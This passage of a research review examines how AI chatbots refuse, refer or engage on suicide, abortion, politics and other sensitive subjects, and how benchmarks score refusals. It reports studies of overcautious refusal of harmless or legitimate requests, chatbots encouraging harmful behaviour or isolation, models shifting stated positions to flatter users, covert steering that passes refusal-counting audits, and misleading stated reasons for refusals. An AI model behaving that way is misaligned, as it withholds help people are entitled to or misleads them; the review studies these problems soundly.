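The score is the average rank of the engagement replies minus the average rank of the resource and handover replies. In the example, it is 4 minus 3, or +1. Since a lower rank is better, a positive score means the person favours resources or a handover. Scores can range from −3 to +3.

Participants who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, compared with +0.54 for those who had and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk. The differences were statistically significant. The people for whom clinicians would most want a handover were therefore the least keen on one, although their average was close to neutral and did not show opposition.

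Participants judged what was appropriate for "someone", which may differ from what they would want for themselves. A ranking made in a calm moment also does not predict behaviour in a crisis. People who have been through a crisis may know things others do not, such as what happened the last time they called a crisis line. Either way, a developer who tested replies on the general public would overestimate how much the people most likely to receive a handover would welcome it.

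Across the whole sample, the favourite reply acknowledged the person and then showed crisis resources. Participants disagreed about an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

### Conflicting evidence on referrals

Several of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed found referrals dismissive, but most people in the later survey wanted chatbots to make referrals. The survey paper's text gives this support as 97.9% of those who had received a referral, while its full breakdown gives 80.3%, with another 18.0% saying it depends on the situation. The lower figure is more credible because it fits the paper's statement that 72% to 87% of people endorsed the most popular behaviours.

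Even 80.3% is a large majority, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The survey asked whether a chatbot should suggest professional support, and nearly everyone who answered had also received warm replies and help organising their thoughts. Their referrals may well have come in addition to other help, whereas U5 got a referral instead of a conversation. He could consistently want a chatbot to give a suicidal person a crisis number and object to being referred to a doctor for mentioning a drink. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how language models handle suicidal disclosures, makes the related point that a crisis referral alone may leave the disclosure unaddressed.

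The samples also differ. Most of the survey's participants were already in care, so they had another source of help. The interviewees came from a separate survey in which fewer than half the users had experienced a refusal, and those who volunteered for a long conversation probably had more to complain about than those who didn't. People can also resent a referral at first and approve of it later, as U2 did.

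People may approve of the advice without acting on it. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between how often a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support and whether participants had contacted a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), where 1 means no link. If 20% of one group contacted a professional, an odds ratio of 1.09 would put the comparison group at 21%, and the ends of the interval would put it at 14% and 32%, so a useful or harmful effect is still possible.

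A real benefit from referrals might not show for several reasons. Almost nine in ten participants had received a referral, which left few people without one for comparison. About half were seeing a therapist anyway. Chatbots may also be more likely to refer people who are doing badly, and those people may find it hardest to call for help.

Chatbot suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer did have a clear link with users contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). If 20% would otherwise have done so, as assumed above, that would raise the share to 33%. These suggestions were also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than referrals to professionals were. It is uncertain whether the suggestions led to the contact, however, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has just mentioned a sister they get on with.

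Earlier evidence also suggests that many people do not call crisis numbers. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half (52.8%) had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. About a third had chosen a chatbot because they feared being judged by the people they might have turned to. Another third had no friend or professional available at the time. One respondent, R30, had nobody to turn to except a boyfriend, who was the source of the problem.

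Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call when a website simply displays the number. The professionals who favour referral may be right about the quality of human help but overestimate how many people will get that help through a standard referral. Neither survey examined how a chatbot should respond once someone has declined a referral.

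### The hypothesis of harm from abrupt refusals

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose that a sudden refusal can harm a person already in distress. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard and adds to whatever made the person seek help.

In Ni and Yang's account, a chatbot's warm replies lead someone to feel safe and disclose more. A disclosure then triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot replies with a scripted warning or a crisis number. The person takes the change as rejection, often when they most need help. They may feel ashamed or abandoned, and may afterwards avoid both chatbots and human help. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which holds that people with a history of rejection are especially sensitive to sudden withdrawal. They also compare the change to a therapist ending treatment abruptly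 without a transition, which professional ethics forbid. They concede that talking to a chatbot is not therapy, because it lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability.

Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis and offer no data of their own. Their main example is one anonymised post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted. The paper discloses that Ni founded a company that works on human–AI interaction in mental health.

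The interviews partially support the hypothesis. U2's anger and sadness and U3's feeling that nobody could help him are the reactions it predicts. There is less support for lasting harm, since U2 eventually came to accept the referral and U6 switched to another chatbot rather than giving up on chatbots altogether. Respondents to the survey by Tang and colleagues expected refusals to be slightly harmful at first and neutral in the long run, whereas the hypothesis predicts harm that grows over time, but the respondents were guessing. Neither the interviews nor the survey separates the effect of the refusal from the distress that came before it.

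A proper test would randomly assign people to an abrupt or a gradual refusal, withhold the same help from both groups, and measure their distress and willingness to seek help over the following weeks. No such trial appears to have been published. The experiments by Zheng and Nahar and their colleagues come closest, but they did not involve people in distress. Researchers could not ethically rebuff suicidal people for an experiment, so a trial would have to start with people who have milder troubles. Ni and Yang propose ending conversations more gently and gradually, and they want such trials to check whether this keeps people in risky conversations for longer.

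Chatbots that continue a conversation instead of refusing can also do harm. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54.0% of participants reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among those with active suicidal thoughts, the share was 66.7%. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from chatbots as the others did, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the difference in reported harm.

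The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) describes interviews in which 19 people valued chatbots as an emotional sanctuary and also called for stronger safeguards. Ni and Yang cite the same interviews for complaints that safeguards felt arbitrary or like rejection. A person can hold both views if they want chatbots to protect people in danger but resent being mistaken for one of them.

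### Sexual health, religion, culture and abuse

These studies are mostly about emotional support, and none focuses on sexual health. Tang and colleagues excluded romantic and sexual role-play from their scenarios. The findings may not apply to someone who asks about contraception or an infection, who probably wants a fact more than a confidant and can more easily look for it elsewhere.

There is little evidence on religion beyond U6 and her prayer. Her case suggests that a rule against supernatural claims may repeatedly interrupt people who pray. An average rating would hide this problem, because the rule will rarely trouble anyone else. Culture may also affect how much harm a refusal does. An advocate for Asian American and Pacific Islander communities told Ajmani and colleagues that starting a conversation about mental health can be a brave step in those communities. If someone first tries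 with a chatbot and it refuses, they may be slower to try again with anyone. That is a guess, because neither Ajmani and colleagues nor Varadarajan and colleagues compared reactions to refusals across cultures, and 77% of the participants in the later survey were white.

The evidence on abuse comes from *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which reports what professionals thought of two such chatbots after testing them. When one tester told one of the chatbots, Wysa, about being abused, it suggested a grounding exercise, a way to calm down by paying attention to one's surroundings. Another tried to discuss homelessness but could not get Wysa to take the situation into account. Wysa did not refuse anything in either conversation, but the testers felt unheard, much as U5 did.

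*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of published concerns, describes a worse case, in which a tester posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot said it was sorry, then said the message showed how much the child cared about connection, which it called "really kind of beautiful". The reply was warm and neither refused nor referred the child to anyone, but a bare referral to a helpline would have been far better.

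## Audits of what chatbots say on sensitive subjects

Auditors send the same scripted messages to many chatbots and classify every reply, so they can compare companies, versions and languages. Interviews and complaints cover only the replies that people remember and choose to report. Because audits involve no users, they show how a chatbot behaves but not whether anyone would feel judged by it or trust it less.

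### The reasons models give

Li and colleagues published a taxonomy with three layers in August 2026. One of the replies they used to calibrate their coding illustrates it. A user asked for a tweet explaining why abortion should be legal and safe worldwide, and Llama 2, an older Meta model, replied that it could not write one that "promotes or glorifies abortion".

The first layer records whether the model complied fully, partially or not at all. Llama 2 wrote no tweet, so this was non-compliance. The second layer records the reason, which here was ethical. The third records the wording. Llama 2's reply was an explicit refusal that included an apology, sympathy for the user's passion and an implication that there was a better way to approach the subject.

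Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 replies. GPT-5.5 chose the same reason as the human coders for 72 of the 77 refusals checked. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time and refused in their own words 77% of the time. The table shows the reasons the models gave for refusing, with sample wordings from the coding manual.

| Reason for refusing | Sample wording | Share of refusals |
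|---|---|---|
| Ethics or law | "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| The developer's rules | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% |
| Missing ability or knowledge | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | 1% |

Li and colleagues argue that giving an ethical reason for a refusal blames the user. But a reply that politely mentions a risk of harm also counts as giving an ethical reason, so the 70% figure overstates how often replies scold users. A stricter label, negative stance, covers only replies that explicitly call the request or its purpose wrong. The rates for the individual models imply that about 62% of all refusals fit this label.

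Even the stricter label includes some replies that few people would take as an accusation. In one calibration example, a user asked about a way to die. The model replied that helping would not be safe or ethical and urged the person to seek support. The coders marked this as negative stance, although the model had condemned only the act of helping. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm received this label. Li and colleagues worry that moral disapproval could deepen the shame such users already feel, but they did not test how anyone reacted.

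The reasons given for refusing varied by company and version. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and usually repeated one stock sentence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. Both companies' models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred an explained refusal to a bare one, so users may find the newer style an improvement, but the experiment did not compare moral explanations with neutral ones.

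These requests were designed to be harmful, and many people would think it reasonable to condemn a request for help with a violent crime. Models refused 95% of such requests but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, which includes medical and legal questions. That category contained only ten requests, and refusal rates ranged from 20% for GPT-4o to 80% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Rules that may not deserve obedience

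Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models take account of how good a rule is, rather than assuming it is good, before refusing to help someone get around it. They used 1,290 invented cases involving authorities from governments and armies to landlords and families. One case involved a journalist working under authoritarian censorship.

Some cases involved a sound rule that a model should uphold. In the rest, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Automated checks removed cases where a moderate, impartial observer might defend the rule.

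Current models, tested in 18 versions and settings, declined 75.4% of requests for help getting around a bad rule. Many of these requests called for knowledge that other people could use to cause harm, such as how to defeat a security system. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

Pattison and colleagues call this "blind refusal", because models decline without regard to whether the rule is defensible. But their figures suggest that models do consider this to some extent. In the less dangerous cases, the models helped with about 40% of requests to get round a bad rule and about 7% of requests to get round a sound one.

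The 75.4% also includes replies that many users would find useful. Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as declining if it left the user unable to do what they had asked about, even if it offered sympathy, general information or legal options. A tenant who wants to evade a discriminatory housing rule but is told how to file a complaint might feel grateful or dismissed, and an audit cannot show which.

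The model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, and did so in more than half of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a bad rule and refuse anyway. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that the model classifying the replies flagged such discussion too often.

The design also omits a reason for caution. The facts in each story were settled, but a real chatbot gets only one side of the story and cannot check it. A tenant may call a rule discriminatory and leave out the reason for it. A model that accepts every such account will also help people evade good rules. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to get round bad rules, far more than most models, but also with 33.5% of requests to get round sound ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the bad-rule requests.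 Pattison and colleagues rate Claude and Gemini as the best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, though no model reliably helped people get round bad rules while upholding good ones.

### Refusals that change without notice

Li and colleagues and Pattison and colleagues each tested models at one point in time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and asked each model to repeat the text of each page. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is probably due to the subject rather than to offensive language.

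The table gives results from July to September 2025. A page counts as inconsistent if the model repeated it in one round and refused it in another.

| Model | Pages refused | Pages on sensitive Chinese topics refused | Inconsistent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 0.10% |

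The Chinese company DeepSeek's model refused many pages about China, but it refused nearly the same ones each time. Its users could learn which subjects to avoid, although they might not accept the refusals. OpenAI's models refused few pages about China, but the pages they refused in some rounds and not others outnumbered those they refused in a typical round. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, especially Joe Biden.

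Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, the share of pages in the abortion category that GPT-5 refused rose from zero to 20%. It newly refused the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues found no OpenAI announcement explaining the change and stress that any link to the bill is speculation.

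These percentages are based on few pages. The 20% for abortion represents two refusals, and the rise for Israel amounts to about four pages. To check whether the results were due to chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. They concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. They did not report a similar check for Israel.

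This kind of inconsistency makes it hard for users to form accurate expectations. If a model refuses a request 75% of the time, two people who each send it once have a 37.5% chance of getting different results (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). One would come to expect help and the other a refusal, and neither could know that the difference was due to chance. A later refusal would surprise the person who got help, who might attribute it to their phrasing or to the chatbot's opinion of them.

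The reasons that models gave for refusing could also mislead users. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, including one refusal to repeat a page on China's persecution of the Uyghurs, yet it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. A user would probably think the refusal was technical, when the real reason may have been the subject. Dai and colleagues suggest that such opacity may erode trust, but they did not measure trust.

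People rarely ask a chatbot to reproduce an encyclopedia page. A model that will not reproduce the page on medical abortion might still give a good answer to someone who asks how much bleeding to expect after taking abortion pills. The September results are a warning that access to sexual health information can change overnight, but they are only weak evidence about how chatbots answer people's own questions on the subject.

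### Political questions

A chatbot's answer to a political question can also depend on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated user first revealed a political leaning through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda assigned the leanings at random, so differences in the replies can be attributed to them.

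On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position with every kind of user and moved it towards the user's. Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, took no position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 stated its position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and hardly ever to anyone else. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated both. All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to take sides. On climate change and Nazism, most held the same position whatever the user believed.

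No single user could discover any of this, because each sees only their own conversation. People on both sides of the abortion debate might be pleased with GPT-5.5's answers and trust it more, unaware that it had answered their opponents differently. A system that never refuses can therefore gain trust by behaving in ways that many of its users would object to if they knew.

Timoneda counts a balanced answer that takes no side as a refusal. Many users would not, and Anthropic found that people seldom ask Claude whom or what to vote for. The companies compare quite differently under the narrower definition in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which measures how often models decline to help when a user asks for one side of a political issue. The rate was 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3. Claude can therefore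 seem among the most or least reticent models, depending on whether the user wants its opinion or help making a case.

Whether a chatbot refuses a question can depend as much on the country it concerns as on the person asking. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Models from Chinese developers refused far more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, which may explain the pattern. Liu and colleagues caution that their comparisons cannot separate the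 effect of regulation from that of training data and other choices by developers.

When the same models received requests in Chinese, they refused less and deflected more, a shift that a count of open refusals would miss. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes models that never refuse but steer their answers to the highest degree the test could measure, and so pass any audit that only counts refusals. Dai and colleagues saw an example of steering when they asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan and it produced a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A user who had asked an open question would have had no original to compare with the reply, and might have taken it for a straightforward answer.

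Steering is hard to measure reliably. According to *Detection Is Cheap*, AI judges flag political framing two to three times as often as human readers do. For this reason, Timoneda used AI judges from two developers and checked their scores against human coding.

### Other languages

Some of the largest differences appear when users ask the same question in another language. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A bilingual user might notice such a gap, but someone who reads only Russian would have no reason to suspect that English speakers were getting answers.

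Government AI institutes from several countries tested how refusals differ across ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that two models generally gave reasons or lawful alternatives in every language when they refused. But human reviewers found the supporting information worse in Farsi than in English. A refusal that offers an alternative may therefore be less useful to a Farsi speaker, even if an auditor would code the Farsi and English replies the same way.

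Refusals were also less direct in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat rejection would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes told users that they should not do what they had asked about, instead of declining to help. An indirect refusal could seem courteous to users in Japan but evasive to users in the United States. The experiments by Zheng and Nahar and their colleagues cannot show whether it does, because they recruited only people in the United States.

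The institutes tested only Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old, on requests involving crime, privacy and similar risks. None of the requests came from someone with a health problem or in distress. Their results also cast doubt on audits that use an AI judge in languages other than English. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, often because it missed harmful advice that followed a warning.

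### After a user declines help

Most tests of how chatbots handle suicidal thoughts stop once the chatbot has suggested a crisis line. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) continued the conversation in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations in English with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history.

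Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed in how long they kept recommending it. Nepal and colleagues measured this persistence as the number of times the user could decline a referral before the chatbot replied without one. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The table covers the five pairs of older and newer versions, plus DeepSeek V4 Pro. The middle two columns count replies made while the user was declining help.

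| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (conversations) | Asked about the user's safety (replies) | Offered to keep talking (replies) | Referred again after the change of subject (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
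| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 90.7% | 97.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |

In all five pairs, the newer version persisted less. The drop was largest for OpenAI's two lines, where average persistence fell by about half, and tiny for the Claude models, whose persistence was already close to zero. Nepal and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they warn against assuming that a newer version is safer.

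The count ended at the first reply without a referral, so a low score could mean either that a chatbot stopped recommending help for good or that it paused to ask about safety before returning to the subject. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped referring almost at once, but it asked about safety in every reply while the user was declining help. After the subject changed, it recommended outside help again in 76% of conversations, compared with only 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newer versions of Claude Opus and GPT Sol recommended help again more often than their predecessors.

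The chatbots were more persistent when the user was in greater danger. On average they sustained 4.27 refusals when the user intended to act and 3.01 when the user had only a passive wish to be dead. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68.4% of the first group of conversations and 40.0% of the second. Persistence still depended much more on the chatbot than on what the user had disclosed.

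One reason to keep recommending help is that people in a crisis often decline at first, and some later change their minds. U2, for example, wished he had listened to ChatGPT sooner. A chatbot that drops the matter may also become the person's only source of support. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, with a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. When the user first declined help, for instance, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Nepal and colleagues contrast this with suicide-response training for laypeople, which teaches them to connect the person with help rather than become their main support.

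Someone who has declined a crisis line five times learns nothing new from a sixth mention of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending help, but it seldom asked whether the user was safe or offered to continue talking. Some people might take this response as concern, while others might feel that the chatbot was hanging up on them, which is how one therapist described a bare referral. A real user who only wanted the referrals to stop could also leave the conversation or claim to feel better. The scripted user could not do either, and could not be persuaded to accept help, so the audit cannot show which approach would lead more people to accept it.

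Chatbots could also ask why the person does not want help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. For one of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, the obstacle was arranging care for a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A crisis number does not arrange that care, but a chatbot that knew about the husband could help the person work out who might stay with him.

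Real users might mention such obstacles without being asked, but the simulated user had no history and gave the same scripted refusals in every conversation. The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces with no added instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Nepal and colleagues suggest adapting the methods of suicide-prevention training, which teaches laypeople to ask about obstacles and help solve them. This approach is still untested with a chatbot asking the questions.

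## What benchmark scores measure and what they leave out

Benchmarks for refusals usually test only a chatbot's first reply. A test like that would have given nearly full marks to all 17 chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues. Benchmarks also differ in whether they count a refusal as good, so the same behavior can raise a chatbot's score on one test and lower it on another.

Suppose a chatbot replies, "I can't help with that. Please speak to a professional." The table shows how that reply would affect four kinds of score.

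| Kind of score | What earns credit | How the reply would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A correct answer or a completed task | Counts as a failure |
| Safety test | Refusing a harmful request | Counts as a success |
| Over-refusal test | Answering a harmless request that sounds harmful | Counts as a failure |
| Preference leaderboard | Winning a user's vote against another model's reply | Usually loses to an answer |

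On the first three, a courteous refusal and an accusing one usually earn the same score. Voters on the leaderboard can react to the wording, but they also react to everything else about the two replies.

### Refusals in capability tests

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate an environment in text. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items and the earlier Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, nearly always because the request triggered restrictions on cyber content. The benchmark counts each refusal as a failure.

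The two models would score 44.9% and 44.2% if the refused items were left out, but they score about 26% and 16% with those items included. The newer model's ten-point lead therefore comes almost entirely from refusing less rather than from greater skill. The lower scores are still the better guide to what a user would get.

### Refusals as a measure of safety

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) examined a leaderboard that averages nine safety tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two whether its replies contain harmful language. The researchers generated new harmful requests, ranked models on them and compared that ranking with the leaderboard's.

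Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. For the whole leaderboard, τ was −0.016, so the rankings agreed on about 49% of pairs, no better than chance. For the seven refusal tests alone, τ was 0.670, so they agreed on 83.5% of pairs. The single safety score averaged two qualities that favoured different models.

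Old prompts can also inflate a model's score. Gemini 3 scored 93.1% on the leaderboard but refused or safely answered only 55.5% of the new requests. Deniz and colleagues favoured difficult requests on which models disagreed, so lower scores were partly by design. Even so, a high score on a public set of prompts is weak evidence about how a model will treat new ones.

A high refusal rate may also mean that a model refuses harmless requests along with dangerous ones. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one with potential for misuse. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

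Weidener and colleagues calculated Youden's J to separate a model's general caution from its ability to tell risky prompts from harmless ones. J is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses 95% of both gets a J of 0, as does a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. In one comparison, half of the 18 models often hedged and then helped with the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no count of refusals cannot show.

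Referrals are especially hard to score. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on unsafe prompts, Anthropic's models often redirected the user to support resources. An automatic classifier coded these replies as engaging with the request, which lowered the models' refusal scores even though they had given no harmful help. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test of mental health ethics, counts directing the user elsewhere as a refusal, but tells the scoring model that a refusal is not in itself an ethical violation. A reply that gives a crisis number could therefore look like a safety failure in the first test and be treated as neutral in the second. Neither label would show whether the chatbot had first acknowledged what the person said.

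### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Researchers built over-refusal tests to catch the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. XSTest, the first of them, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, it found across 32 models that the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

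Models that help build such tests can make the same mistake. *OR-Bench* gives the example of a question about which stock trading methods are illegal, which a model could label as toxic because it contained the word "illegal". To address this, the researchers had a model without moderation answer the question, then checked whether the answer was harmful.

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer separates leading models. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. Depending on the benchmark, a developer could cite the study as proof that over-refusal is nearly solved, or a critic could cite it as proof that over-refusal is common.

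Scoring rules differ too. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a safe but only partly helpful answer as a success on FalseReject, but counts a partial refusal as an error on XSTest. A vague, cautious answer about medication could therefore pass FalseReject and fail XSTest.

The XSTest formula combines errors on 250 safe prompts and 200 harmful ones into a single rate. A model that refused everything would get all the safe prompts wrong, for an error rate of 250/450, or 56%, while a model that answered everything would get all the harmful prompts wrong, for a rate of 200/450, or 44%. The model with no safeguards scores better only because the set contains more safe prompts than harmful ones.

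Reporting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. The table gives results on the new prompts that Deniz and colleagues generated. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
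| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

In this selection, every gain on one measure goes with a loss on the other. Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training does not enable models to properly separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Kim and Kumar (2026) suggest a reason in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. In the open models they tested, reasoning about safety often served as a "rubber stamp" for a decision instead of helping to resolve an ambiguous request. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 exceeded 92% on both measures, so a model can be fairly safe without refusing as many harmless requests as Claude 3.5, which refused a third of them.

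None of these figures includes help that a model withholds silently. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) scored refusals and disclaimers separately when models translated or summarised court texts. Models refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. The researchers also tried to score whether models had sanitised the text, but gave up because the three models judging this could not do so consistently. A translation that softened a victim's testimony without saying so would have counted as neither a refusal nor a disclaimer.

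The scores may also understate how much moderation people encounter. Weidener and colleagues accessed the models through developer interfaces, as many researchers do. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared such interfaces with the chat websites of major commercial models and found that the websites consistently applied stricter moderation.

### Rare refusals and the people who meet them

On a preference leaderboard, even very unpopular refusals can have almost no effect on a model's score. In the Chatbot Arena data, ethical refusals made up 2.66% of replies and won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for normal replies. The expected win rate of a model that refused at that rate and otherwise gave normal replies would be:

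0.9734 × 36% + 0.0266 × 8% ≈ 35.3%

That is about 0.7 points lower than it would be if the model never refused. Using the 37.5-point penalty Pasch estimated with controls would raise the loss to 1.0 point. A leaderboard also ranks models against one another, so a model whose competitors refuse just as often may not fall in the ranking.

A person using the model is much more likely to notice ethical refusals. Over 30 such prompts, the chance of meeting at least one is about 55% (1 − 0.9734^30).

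This calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of a refusal, whatever happened before, and that all users send similar prompts. Suppose instead that all the refusals fell on a tenth of users. Each of them would have a 26.6% chance of a refusal on every prompt, or about eight refusals in 30 prompts. Only 10% of users would get a refusal, instead of 55%, but the leaderboard penalty would still be 0.7 points. Somebody who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about suicidal thoughts could easily be in that tenth.

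Refusals may also make further refusals more likely. In one of Jordan's tests, models first refused one request and then received an unrelated one that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. All five models with at least 20 such requests became less likely to answer. A user who has just been refused may therefore be more likely to be refused again than the average suggests.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect users. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this randomness as a natural experiment in the logs of 15 models, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

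Of the thirteen comparisons precise enough to interpret, seven showed that a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for what people had asked made a large difference. For one model, Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap fell to 3 points after the adjustment. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, so an unadjusted comparison overstates the effect of refusals.

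The effect of refusals also depended on the users. GPT-4o's refusals reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample of riskier conversations. The model was the same in both cases, so a score that described only the model could not have predicted both figures.

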